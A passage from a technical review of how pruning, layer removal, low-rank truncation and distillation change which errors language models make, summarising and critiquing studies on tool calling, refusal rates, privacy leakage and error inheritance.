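Those results show that the percentage of weights removed is a bad measure of damage. Removing a badly chosen 3% can do more harm than removing a well-chosen 50%, and removing 30% at random raised Mistral's perplexity above 41,000 in Rath and Maliakkal's tests. The damage also depends on the task. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) reports that a model pruned with Wanda could lose about 30% of its weights before its accuracy at recalling facts from memory fell by a twentieth. It could lose 40% before the same drop if the prompt contained the relevant text, and 50% on a task it learned from examples in the prompt.

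Mild pruning, which removes 10 to 20% of the weights by a sensible method, does little damage of either kind. Monjur, Nahin and Chhabra (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling*, found that two reasoning models pruned this lightly usually matched the originals on four mathematics and science tests and sometimes beat them. The exception was magnitude pruning at 20%, which hurt the weaker model. Dutta and colleagues found that flips under Wanda increased steadily with the pruning ratio while accuracy barely changed. In the bias study, however, only about 1% or fewer of the unbiased questions changed at 10% pruning. The conjecture is probably right for mild pruning, mostly because mild pruning does so little new damage. Nobody seems to have counted a lightly pruned agent's errors by type, as Jang and colleagues did for quantization.

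When pruning removes around 50 to 60% of the weights, the errors that become more common are mostly ones the model already made, such as stereotyping and looping, and many of the lost answers still rank near the top of the model's candidates. The conjecture is right about the result here more often than about the reason, because several of these changes consistently go in one direction, which can also make an old error rarer. The conjecture fails by 70%, when Gemma guesses on questions it used to handle well and the reasoning models fail to stop where stopping had been nearly certain, much as quantized models break down at 2 bits.

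## What happens when whole layers or neurons are removed?

Removing whole layers can do much more damage than removing scattered weights. One small model stopped producing correct tool calls after losing two of its sixteen layers.

### Choosing which layers to delete

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, introduced Block Influence, a widely used score for choosing layers ("blocks" in most of these papers). They run sample text through the model and compare the vector that enters each layer, $x_i$, with the vector that leaves it, $x_{i+1}$. The score is one minus the cosine similarity of the two, averaged over all tokens:

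$$\mathrm{BI}_i = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_i \cdot x_{i+1}}{\|x_i\| \, \|x_{i+1}\|}\right]$$

If the vector (3, 4) enters a layer and (4, 4) leaves it, their cosine similarity is 0.99, so the layer's score is 0.01. If (0, 4) leaves instead, the similarity is 0.8 and the score is 0.2. The method deletes the layers with the lowest scores.

Many layers score low because the running vector grows with depth while each layer's update stays roughly the same size, so later updates turn the vector less. But a small turn can still be essential to a later layer, and Block Influence doesn't measure that. It also ignores changes in the vector's length, since cosine similarity depends only on direction.

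When Men and colleagues deleted 9 of the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B, its score on the MMLU exam questions fell only from 45.4 to 44.0, but its summarisation score fell from 19.40 to 0.67. They suspect that errors accumulate when a model has to write text instead of choosing an option. Quantizing the original model to 4 bits gave an MMLU score of 44.9.

### What the next layer receives

In the original model, the vector that reaches the first layer after the cut is

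$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + \sum_{k} f_k(x_k)$$

where $f_k$ is the update from deleted layer $k$. The pruned model passes on $x_{\text{before}}$ unchanged, so the error is the whole sum. Nothing forces that sum to be small or to average zero.

In *Ghosted Layers*, Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026) tried to restore the missing sum with a single matrix fitted on a small amount of text. After they deleted 7 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, its average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tasks fell from 67.8% to 42.6%. Inserting the matrix at the cut raised it to 60.0% without retraining. Much of the damage on these tasks therefore came from later layers receiving the wrong input, rather than from losing calculations that only the deleted layers could do. The choice of layers mattered nearly as much. Deleting seven layers selected by Block Influence, instead of one continuous stretch,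 left accuracy at 57.1% without the matrix.

### Tool calls and mathematics break first

The most detailed study of agent skills comes from October 2026. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, used Block Influence to prune four models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They tested six capabilities:

- function calling, which requires the right function name and arguments
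- mathematics
- structured output, which means writing data in JSON, a standard text format, to a given specification
- instruction following
- safety, which means refusing unsafe requests and answering harmless ones
- knowledge, on MMLU questions

The table shows retention, the pruned model's score divided by the original's.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
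| Layers removed | 2 of 16 | 7 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 16 |
| Function calling | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Structured output | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Instruction following | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Safety | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Safety, corrected for chance | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Knowledge | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Knowledge, corrected for chance | −0.05 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.09 |

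The correction matters because guessing earns points on some tests. If $s$ is the original score, $s'$ the pruned score and $\kappa$ the score from guessing, corrected retention is

$$\frac{s' - \kappa}{s - \kappa}$$

On the knowledge test, guessing among four options gives $\kappa = 0.25$. Llama's score started at only 0.32 and fell to about 0.25, so the model kept 76% of its score but did no better than guessing. For safety, $\kappa = 0.5$ because a model that refuses everything gets half the points. The other four tests have no such floor.

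Dhoka and colleagues also compared the order in which capabilities break across the four models. Their statistic, Kendall's W, is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement. It is 0.92 for the uncorrected scores and 0.62 for the corrected ones. Guessing had raised the knowledge and safety scores in every model, which made the rankings look more alike than they were. After correction, function calling and mathematics are still among the worst-hit capabilities in all four models, but the order of the others depends on the model.

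Removing even a few layers can make some capabilities collapse suddenly. With one layer removed, Llama kept at least 75% of every capability except mathematics, where it kept 35%. With two removed, it lost all function calling. Qwen lost nearly all its function calling and mathematics by the time four of its 28 layers were removed. This looks more like the collapse under 2-bit quantization than the mild damage at 4 bits, though models this small may also be unusually fragile.

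### Is unreadable output a new failure?

Most of the failed calls from Llama and Qwen were malformed. After pruning, Llama wrote a parseable call on 6% of the function-calling prompts, and Qwen on none.

Dhoka and colleagues report scores but not failure sets. Their scores still limit how common unparseable calls could have been before pruning, because a correct call must be parseable. The original Llama got 54% of its calls right, so at most 46% were unparseable, compared with 94% after pruning. For Qwen, the share rose from at most 14% to 100%. The pruned models therefore produced unparseable calls on many prompts that the original models had handled correctly. We can't tell whether this failure was new to the models, because the rate before pruning could have been anywhere from zero to those limits.

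Many small disturbances could in principle produce Llama's result, so such a large increase also doesn't prove that pruning reversed decisions the model had been sure of. A call contains many tokens, and one wrong bracket can ruin it. If a call has 30 tokens and each has an independent 9% chance of breaking it, only about 6% of calls would work.

To settle this, someone would have to sort the unparseable outputs from both the original and pruned models by type, such as a missing bracket, an explanation in place of a call, or endless repetition. The original model's margins at the tokens where the pruned model first goes wrong would show whether those decisions were close. The predictions for each test item are public, so if they include the full text, someone could sort them without running the models again.

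Removing a layer can damage even the first token of an answer, which makes it less likely that small errors building up over many tokens explain all of the damage. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed one layer at a time from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models 200 problems such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B substantially lowered accuracy. The models' text stayed mostly fluent near the worst drops in mathematics and code.

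The kind of error also depended on which layer was removed. Removing layer 23 from a Qwen model left far more unbalanced parentheses in its code, while removing layer 24 from a Mistral model made it ramble after giving a valid answer, with no corresponding drop in its scores. These results suggest that particular skills depend on some layers more than others. If deletion only changed decisions that were already close, roughly the same weak points should fail whichever layer was removed. The results don't show that the errors were new, because unpruned models can also leave parentheses open.

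### Removing neurons instead of layers

*Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (Martra, 2025) removed neurons from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 models. Each neuron in these models has two sets of incoming weights. Martra subtracted the lowest weight from the highest in each set, added the two differences, and removed the neurons with the smallest totals.

In the base models, which have no training in following instructions, knowledge fell while instruction following improved slightly. The version of the 1B model that did have such training behaved differently:

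| Llama-3.2-1B | Base, original | Base, 40% of neurons removed | Instruction-trained, original | Instruction-trained, 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 0.311 | 0.269 | 0.456 | 0.261 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.066 | 0.021 | 0.339 | 0.017 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 0.104 | 0.152 | 0.364 | 0.146 |

So instruction following held up only where there was little of it to begin with. Martra suggests that pruning removes what instruction training added and leaves the base model's ability intact. But the pruned base model probably passes some of the checks by accident. With 60% of its neurons removed, its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 11.6 to 323, which is too much damage for it to be following instructions in any real sense, yet it scored 0.137 on instruction following, above the unpruned model's 0.104.

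The damage depends heavily on how the neurons are chosen. On a test of predicting a passage's last word, removing 10% of neurons by Martra's rule raised perplexity from 5.4 to 17.9, while removing 10% by the size (L2 norm) of their weights raised it to 551. We therefore can't assume that Martra's pattern holds for other ways of choosing neurons.

### Healing brings back scores, not necessarily the old errors

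Developers usually heal a model with missing layers in a short training run before they use it. In the study by Dhoka and colleagues, the unpruned model writes the answers that the pruned model then learns to reproduce. They kept only the answers that showed the intended skill, such as valid JSON or a correct final number. (Models that developers prune and then distil on billions of tokens are a separate case.)

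The table shows retention after healing on an equal mixture of text for all the skills.

| | Llama | Qwen | SmolLM2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling, 1 million tokens | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Function calling, 4.48 million | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics, 1 million | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, 4.48 million | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Dhoka and colleagues also tested a planner that ran 21 short trials to choose the best mixture for a healing run of 1 million tokens. The trials used another 3.48 million tokens. The equal mixture matched or beat every planned mixture when it was given the same total of 4.48 million tokens. Mathematics recovers slowly, and short trials can't show whether a skill is recovering slowly or will never recover.

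Even healing aimed at a single test did not restore the original models' scores. Shrestha and colleagues trained all the weights of a pruned Llama-3.1-8B on the original model's own solutions to GSM8K training problems. Its score on new GSM8K problems rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the original. A pruned Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% for the original.

A recovered score also gives little information about which errors the healed model makes. The original OLMo got 54% of its function calls right, and the healed one got about 53%. With those scores, both models could be right on as few as 7% of the prompts. The overlap is surely much larger, but it can't be calculated from these scores.

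Healing can even fix errors that the original model made. The original Llama produced valid structured output for 32% of prompts. The healed model, trained on a mixture weighted towards the most damaged skills, did so for about 65%.

Other old failures come back because the healing text contains them, so whether a failure survives pruning and healing can depend on that text as much as on the missing layers. The unpruned Qwen refused 51% of harmless requests. After pruning and healing on the equal mixture, which includes Qwen's own refusals, it refused 59% at 1 million tokens and 52% at 4.48 million. When the planner gave Qwen no safety text, the healed model refused only 6% of harmless requests, but its refusals of unsafe requests also fell, from 97% before pruning to 50%.

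### Smart-home assistants that refuse to act

In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues at Amazon (2026) examined what damage remains after healing in models that control household devices. They pruned four Qwen models and fine-tuned both the pruned and the original versions on the same 50,001 examples. For a request such as "dim the bedroom light to 50", the model must choose an operation, a device, an argument (brightness) and a value.

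Pruning 10% reduced accuracy by less than 0.6% in seven of eight combinations of dense model and method. Pruning 50% reduced accuracy by an average of 24.2% for the choice of device and 21.1% for the choice of operation. Zhang and colleagues say this amplified an existing difficulty, since choosing the device was already the weakest part before pruning. But the choice of operation suffered almost as much, and high initial accuracy offered little protection elsewhere. Accuracy started similarly high on simple and impossible requests, but fell faster on the simple ones.

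The clearest change was in refusals. The unpruned Qwen3-4B wrongly refused 7.7% of feasible requests in HomeBench, one of the three test sets. At 50% pruning, it wrongly refused 56.2% when one method removed layers and 80.8% when another removed channels inside the layers. The model with channels removed also correctly withheld action on 99.9% of impossible requests, so a test containing only those requests would have hidden the problem.

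False refusals already happened before compression and became seven to ten times as common afterwards, so by error type this counts as amplification. Symmetric noise in the margins can't have caused the increase, because it could have raised the refusal rate to about 54% at most. Zhang and colleagues suggest that refusing is easier than working out a precise command, so a weakened model refuses instead. The fine-tuning may have encouraged this. About 40% of the HomeBench test requests are impossible, and if the training examples are similar, refusal is often the correct answer in training.

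Removing experts, the small subnetworks that a mixture-of-experts model chooses among for each token, was much less harmful. Zhang and colleagues removed 70% of the experts from a 35-billion-parameter model, leaving about 12.5 billion parameters, and accuracy changed by a statistically insignificant 0.37%. Each token still passed through eight experts.

Individual answers changed even though the average stayed stable. Across ten versions of the model, with 0 to 90% of the experts removed, 14.1% of HomeBench requests switched between right and wrong at least once, as did 33.7% of the requests that the model could only partly carry out. Three sampled runs of the unpruned model gave 18.4% for those same partly achievable requests, so some of the switching may have nothing to do with the missing experts. The 33.7% and 18.4% aren't directly comparable, because the first covers ten separately fine-tuned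 versions and the second covers three random draws from a single model. Fine-tuning the unpruned model several times, without sampling its answers, would show how much of the switching comes from the training alone.

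## Does low-rank compression create failures that pruning does not?

In one test, low-rank truncation caused a failure that pruning did not, though it probably made an existing failure far more common rather than creating a new one. In *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, Kennedy and Kennedy (2026) asked models to read out the steps of a written procedure. A lightly truncated Mistral-7B listed many steps that didn't belong to the procedure, while a pruned version did not, even though its perplexity was higher.

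### Reading out a procedure

Each prompt contains two fictional operating procedures, a target and a distractor. A procedure has ten ordered steps and an eleventh that applies only under a certain condition. The model must list the exact steps of the target, once with the system in maintenance mode and once without. Kennedy and Kennedy count a step in the answer as invented if it is used somewhere in the test but is not in the target procedure. With 24 procedures, three random seeds and two versions of the question, each compressed model answers 144 queries. The result is the difference between its count of invented steps and the original model's.

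The low-rank models use plain SVD truncation, applied to each matrix separately, and the pruned models use magnitude pruning. Perplexity is relative to the original model.

| Model | Compression | Perplexity | Added steps per query | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | SVD, light | 1.069 | +1.729 | 1.076 to 2.424 |
| | SVD, heavier | 1.201 | +2.931 | 2.153 to 3.750 |
| | Pruning | 1.176 | −0.146 | −0.375 to 0.035 |
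| Llama-3.1-8B | SVD, light | 1.089 | +0.056 | 0.000 to 0.167 |
| | SVD, heavier | 1.290 | +1.285 | 0.743 to 1.882 |
| | Pruning | 1.289 | +0.069 | 0.021 to 0.125 |
| Qwen3-8B | SVD | 1.17 | +0.208 | 0.042 to 0.375 |
| | Pruning | 1.17 | 0.000 | 0 to 0 |

At similar perplexity, SVD added more wrong steps than pruning in all three models. Pruning also did some harm, since the Llama interval excludes zero, but it added only about ten wrong steps in 144 queries.

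Kennedy and Kennedy also claim that such models pass the usual quality checks, including a perplexity no more than 1.15 times the original's. Only the lightly truncated Mistral clearly supports this. They mark the Qwen model as passing, although its ratio of 1.17 is over their limit, and the Llama model that stayed within the limit added almost no steps. The Qwen run was also small, with two queries for each of twelve procedures, so the whole increase is about five steps across 24 queries.

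The "fidelity" in the title refers to a different Qwen model, which took 0.643 more steps per query (0.171 to 1.229) even though it predicted text better than a model with randomly allocated truncation. But predicting text better than another damaged model doesn't show that it was close to the original.

Although Kennedy and Kennedy call this an agent test, the model gives one answer per query. It has no tools and gets no error message that might help it recover, so the counts can't show what would happen over a long run.

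### An old confusion, made more common

Kennedy and Kennedy count steps from the distractor procedure as invented, even though that procedure is in the prompt. They don't count steps that the model made up in its own words, because those aren't on their list. Much of what they measured could therefore be confusion between two procedures that the model had just read, so their count can't establish their claim that the extra steps "appear in no instruction" the model received.

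The original Mistral made this error too. Pruning lowered the count by 0.146 steps per query, and a count can't go below zero, so the original must have listed at least 21 wrong steps across its 144 queries. Light truncation therefore increased the number of wrong steps by a factor of at most about 13. For Qwen, pruning left the counts unchanged, which suggests that the original made no such errors. However, finding no errors in 24 queries is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 12%.

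The width of the intervals suggests that the wrong steps come in bursts. If the lightly truncated Mistral had scattered its extra steps independently over the queries, the interval would run from roughly 1.5 to 2.0. The real one is three times as wide. It is close to what we'd see if the model listed ten wrong steps in about one query in six and none in the others, which would give 1.1 to 2.3. The same calculation nearly reproduces the intervals for the two heavier SVD models. (Large differences between procedures could also widen the intervals.)

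So one mistake may account for ten "invented" steps. The model might start on the wrong procedure, or it might finish the right one and then continue into the wrong one. Step recall, the share of the target procedure's steps that appear in the answer, would distinguish these cases because it would be low in the first and high in the second. Kennedy and Kennedy measured step recall but don't report the figures.

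All this looks like amplification, but not for the reason that Jang and colleagues proposed. If the choice between the two procedures had just been close, pruning should have caused more wrong steps too. But the pruned Mistral listed no more of them than the original, even though it had more general damage than the lightly truncated one. Truncation seems either to bias the choice in one direction or to damage something the choice depends on, such as keeping track of which procedure a step came from. Logging the model's scores for the target's next step and the distractor's each time it starts a new step would show which explanation is right.

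### Does the structure of the error explain it?

Kennedy and Kennedy's explanation is that a weight error causes this failure when it is both large and concentrated in a few directions. They measure the two properties over all the compressed matrices $t$:

$$\text{coherent fraction} = \frac{\sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{8} \sigma_i^2(\Delta W_t)}{\sum_t \|\Delta W_t\|_F^2}, \qquad \text{error rate} = \frac{\sum_t \|\Delta W_t\|_F^2}{\sum_t \|W_t\|_F^2}$$

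Here $\sigma_i(\Delta W_t)$ is the $i$-th largest singular value of the weight error, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries, called the energy. The coherent fraction is the share of the error's energy in its eight strongest directions. The error rate is the energy of the error divided by the energy of the weights. The screen needs no test data and rejects a model if the coherent fraction is above 0.007 and the error rate is above 0.01.

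| Compressed model | Coherent fraction | Error rate | Screen | Procedure test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SVD, light | 0.0080 | 0.0159 | Fail | Fail |
| Mistral, SVD, heavier | 0.0079 | 0.0310 | Fail | Fail |
| Mistral, pruning | 0.0054 | 0.0319 | Pass | Pass |
| Llama, SVD, light | 0.0090 | 0.0065 | Pass | Pass |
| Llama, SVD, heavier | 0.0090 | 0.0121 | Fail | Fail |
| Llama, pruning | 0.0060 | 0.0073 | Pass | Pass |

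The screen classifies all six models correctly, but Kennedy and Kennedy fitted its thresholds to these same six models. They computed the two statistics for a range of other truncation and pruning levels but did not run the procedure test at those levels. A much simpler rule, rejecting any SVD model with an error rate above 0.01, does equally well on the six. The table therefore can't separate the effect of concentration from that of any other difference between truncation and pruning.

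Only the pruned Mistral tests whether concentration matters, because the pruned Llama would have passed on its error rate alone. Still, the comparison within Mistral is a good one, because the heavier SVD model and the pruned model have nearly the same error rate and similar perplexity. The SVD model added 2.9 steps per query, while the pruned model added none. The size of the weight error can't explain that difference, so the kind of error must matter somehow.

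The difference in concentration is small, though. Even in the Llama SVD models, over 99% of the error's energy lies outside the top eight directions. The error is spread out because truncation removes a large number of directions, the weakest in the matrix. If it removed 1,000 equally strong directions, any eight of them would hold 0.8% of the error's energy.

Random noise provides a baseline. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, use the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the range of singular values to expect in a random matrix. For noise in an $m \times n$ matrix with $m \le n$, the strongest direction holds about

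$$\frac{(1+\sqrt{m/n})^2}{m}$$

of the energy. Eight such directions hold about 0.8% in a 4096×4096 matrix and 0.5% in a 4096×14336 one. Those are the shapes of most of the weights in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and an average weighted by matrix size comes to about 0.56%. By this measure the pruning errors, at 0.54% and 0.60%, look like pure noise, and the SVD errors are about one and a half times as concentrated.

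Even that gap may partly reflect how the error was distributed across the matrices. Kennedy and Kennedy pruned all matrices equally but used a sensitivity measure to decide how much to truncate each one. If most of the truncation fell on the square matrices, random noise of the same size would have crossed the 0.7% threshold too. They don't report the distribution.

Their quantization results also fit the explanation poorly. A moderately quantized model passed the test despite a higher perplexity than the failing SVD model. But when they quantized the model more heavily, to about the SVD model's error rate, it failed, adding 0.10 steps per query (0.029 to 0.20), or only about seven steps over 70 queries. If that result is real, a large enough error can cause the failure without being concentrated, because rounding error should resemble noise.

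A better measure of damage would take account of what the model does with each direction. For a single matrix, Tang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *GA-SVD*, approximate the increase in loss as

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_s \, \Delta W \, \Sigma_x \, \Delta W^T\right)$$

where $\Sigma_x$ describes which directions the inputs use and $\Sigma_s$ describes how much each output direction affects the loss, both measured on text that the compressed model writes. According to this formula, a concentrated error does no harm if the inputs never use its directions. Kennedy and Kennedy's coherent fraction ignores the inputs entirely.

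One could test their explanation by replacing the SVD error's directions with random ones while keeping its singular values, which would preserve the error's size and concentration. If the wrong steps then disappeared, the cause would be the particular directions that truncation removes.

### When removing weak directions helps

Removing weak directions can also make errors rarer. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) introduced LASER, which truncates one or a few chosen matrices and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, truncating a single matrix raised accuracy on factual questions, such as what a person's native language is, from 13.1% to 24.0%. Perplexity got slightly worse, rising from 4.8 to at most 5.0.

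Sharma and colleagues report that as they truncated more, the model gained correct answers without losing any, whereas noise with an average of zero would have lost some. On the questions that improved, the original model had mostly answered with common words such as "the" or "of". When they kept only the weak directions, the model produced either common words or a wrong answer of the right kind. They suggest that the weak directions hold competing answers that interfere with the right one. The gains were largest for facts that are rare in the training text.

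These gains depend on choosing the right matrix. For every model and task, Sharma and colleagues searched for the best setting on a fifth of the questions and tested it on the rest. Llama-2-7B improved from 44.8% to 63.4% on one reasoning test but only from 35.6% to 37.6% on the factual questions. Truncating early layers generally hurt performance. Methods that compress a whole model usually truncate matrices throughout it, so they won't reliably produce these gains.

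Staats and colleagues found that a model's smallest singular values matter more after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT, a small older model, to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning had little effect on the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. They infer that truncating an aligned model could undo its alignment, though they did not test an aligned model.

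This may not explain the result of the procedure test, even though fine-tuning is how models learn to follow precise instructions. Kennedy and Kennedy describe their test as "base-model prompted". If that means the models had no instruction training, truncation had little of that training to remove.

### Private details and moral judgements

Few other studies have tested the behaviour of low-rank models. In the broadest, *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) compressed the base version of Llama-2-13B with three methods, including plain SVD. They set the compression strength by the share of the summed singular values that they kept. In one test, the prompt contains private details, such as an email address or a social security number, and the model is later asked for them. In another, the model judges whether an action is wrong.

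| | Original | SVD, 70% kept | SVD, 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed private details | 5.67% | 47.25% | 56.58% |
| Refused | 2.42% | 0.00% | 0.08% |
| Revealed details, after examples of refusing | 3.33% | 23.63% | 29.21% |
| Refused, after examples of refusing | 49.33% | 48.96% | 40.79% |
| Correct moral judgements | 52.92% | 41.87% | 12.84% |
| Correct moral judgements, after examples | 63.11% | 64.77% | 56.71% |

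The original model already revealed private details, but low-rank compression made this eight to ten times as common. Asante and colleagues attribute the increase to the loss of directions the model needs to refuse, but their figures mostly contradict this. Without examples, the original refused only 2.42% of the time, so lost refusals can't account for an increase of more than 40 percentage points. With examples, the 70% model refused as often as the original but revealed details seven times as often.

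The compressed model may copy more from its prompt, as Chrysostomou and colleagues found for pruned models writing summaries. That would also fit a second result from Asante and colleagues, who tested whether the model could reproduce email addresses from its training data. The leakage rate fell from at least 1.9% to about 0.1% with 70% kept, so the model recalled less private training data even though it got better at repeating text in its prompt.

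The drop in moral judgement is probably smaller than it looks. Guessing between two possible answers should score about 50%, so the original model was barely better than guessing, and the compressed model's 12.84% is too low to result from guessing alone. The compressed model scored 56.71% when given a few examples, which suggests that much of the problem was the format of its answers.

Asante and colleagues also conclude that compression tends to make models more robust to inputs altered to mislead them. In Qwen-2.5-7B, altering pairs of questions this way cut accuracy by 63.4 points before compression but by only 0.02 points after compression to 50%. But a model that ignored its input would also lose no accuracy, and they don't report the compressed model's accuracy on the unaltered questions.

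They did not test pruning alongside SVD, so their study can't show whether any of these failures is specific to low-rank compression.

### Practical methods remain mostly untested

Kennedy and Kennedy's result may not carry over to the low-rank methods people would use in practice. SVD-LLM and its successors account for the inputs, so their errors lie in different directions from those of plain truncation. Kennedy and Kennedy also truncated only lightly. The more heavily truncated Llama model had a budget of 0.98, which seems to mean it kept 98% of its size, yet its perplexity rose by 29%.

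Practical methods compress models much more than that. *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (2026) reports the average accuracy of a compressed LLaMA-7B on six multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 32.5%. With SVD-LLM, the model scored 48.8% after losing 20% of its parameters, 40.0% after losing 40% and 33.3% after losing 60%. With plain SVD, it scored 32.8% after losing only 20%. A model reduced to guessing must fail questions that the original answered correctly, as happens under heavy pruning and 2-bit quantization.

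At milder levels, most of the evidence comes from perplexity and multiple-choice questions, the main measures in recent papers such as *LACE-SVD* (2026) and *Zero Sum SVD* (2026). Tang and colleagues criticise this practice, and found that SVD-LLM lost more on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, than on the MMLU exam questions. The agent benchmark by Dong and colleagues covers quantization and pruning but no low-rank method.

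Nobody seems to have tested a model compressed with SVD-LLM on multi-turn agent tasks and sorted its errors by type. An easy first step would be to repeat the procedure test with SVD-LLM, ideally counting steps copied from the distractor separately from steps that appear nowhere in the prompt.

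## Does a distilled student inherit its teacher's failures or acquire its own?

Distilled students repeat some of their teacher's mistakes, and training can also give them failures the teacher doesn't have. Of the four methods, distillation fits the conjecture of Jang and colleagues least well, because training shifts the student's decisions in a definite direction.

The student can start as a model with random weights, a pruned copy of the teacher, or an existing small model, and the last two already have failures of their own before distillation begins.

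### Sharing a mistake is not the same as inheriting it

Distilled students copy their teachers only partly. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that student image classifiers could make very different predictions from their teachers, even when they had the same architecture and could have matched them perfectly. These same-size students often generalise better than their teachers, so disagreement isn't necessarily damage. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that same-size students never agreed fully with their teachers, although closer agreement went with larger gains from distillation. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between agreement and performance.

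Sharing many mistakes with its teacher doesn't prove that a student inherited them either, because models with no teacher in common also share mistakes. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that both get a question wrong often give the same wrong answer. In a set of 349 models, this was about 7 points more common for models from the same company and 8 points for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers. Since distillation usually makes a student more accurate, it could increase the overlap without passing on any particular mistake. To rule out this explanation, a study needs to compare the distilled student with the same student trained without the teacher.

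Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, made that comparison with small classifiers in particle physics. The models had to pick out jets (sprays of particles) produced by top quarks from more common background jets. Each of five fresh students learned from each of six teachers, and also trained once with no teacher. In all 30 pairs, the distilled student wrongly accepted more of the background jets its teacher had wrongly accepted than the same student did when trained without a teacher. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher did. Better accuracy alone can't easily explain that, because every teacher made the students more accurate.

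Still, distillation removed many more mistakes than it added. The main exception was the tenth of top jets on which the teacher was least confident. The teacher misclassified about half of these as background, and distillation made students more likely to repeat those mistakes than if they had trained alone. These results may be too favourable for language models trained only on a teacher's text, because the students here also learned from the true labels, which could correct the teacher.

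*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that distillation passes on errors disproportionately. When the teacher gives some probability to a wrong answer, the loss trains the student to do the same. It trains the student just as strongly to match the teacher's right answers, but the student would have learned many of those anyway. The teacher's errors can therefore be the clearest sign of its influence even if they are only a small part of what the student learns.

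### Planting an error in the teacher

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, avoided chance overlap by giving teachers an error that their students almost never made. They fine-tuned the teachers to stop an eight-item list after the seventh item in about a fifth of their outputs. The students were existing small models, already tuned for the task, and made this error in at most one of 808 outputs.

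The researchers then distilled the students in three ways. The first method trained them on text the teacher had written. The other two used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities at every token. One of these used forward KL, the divergence defined at the start of this report, which weights each token by the teacher's probability. The other used reverse KL, which swaps the two models and weights each token by the student's probability.

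The table shows how many percentage points the error rate rose after 42 training steps for the on-policy methods and 71 for training on the teacher's text.

| Student | Teacher's error rate | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Teacher's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.4% | under 0.05 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.8% | 0 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | −0.1 | 14.8 | 22.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 20.8% | 0 | 23.4 | 20.0 |

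Let $p$ be the student's probability of making the error at the point where the list could end, and $q$ the teacher's. Each visit to that point moves the student's log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, in proportion to

$$\text{reverse KL: } 2p(1-p)\left(\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right), \qquad \text{forward KL: } 2(q-p)$$

With $q = 0.2$ and $p = 0.0007$, the gradient size is 0.008 for reverse KL and 0.4 for forward KL, about 50 times as large. Both gradients are zero only when $p = q$, so reverse KL should eventually bring the student to the teacher's error rate too. In runs five times as long, three of eight Qwen3 students did reach that rate, while the other five stayed near zero. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the formula therefore doesn't predict speed well. To test the cause directly, they gave reverse KL the gradient size of forward KL at this one decision, and the student acquired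 the error in every run for both pairs of models they tried.

If the student already makes the teacher's error, even rarely, reverse KL is enough to make it more common. A Qwen3 student that began with the error in 1.3% of its outputs reached about 20% within 42 steps. Relative to the student's starting point, an old failure grew and no new one appeared, as Jang and colleagues predict. But the cause is a pull towards the teacher's error rate, not noise that averages zero. By the same formula, a teacher that never made the error would make it rarer in the student.

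A student can also acquire an error it has never made when distillation corrects a related decision. The researchers built a student that often ran past the end of the list but never stopped early. Reverse-KL distillation from a teacher that sometimes stopped early corrected the overrun but caused early stops in 9% of outputs. Distillation from a teacher without that error corrected the overrun just as well and caused almost no early stops.

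Whether a failure counts as inherited can depend on how specifically errors are classified. In another test, the teacher sometimes replaced a real item ID with a particular wrong one, ten tokens long. Students trained with forward KL learned to depart from the real ID, but they didn't reproduce the teacher's wrong one. Their failure counts as inherited if all wrong IDs are treated as the same error, but as new if the exact strings must match.

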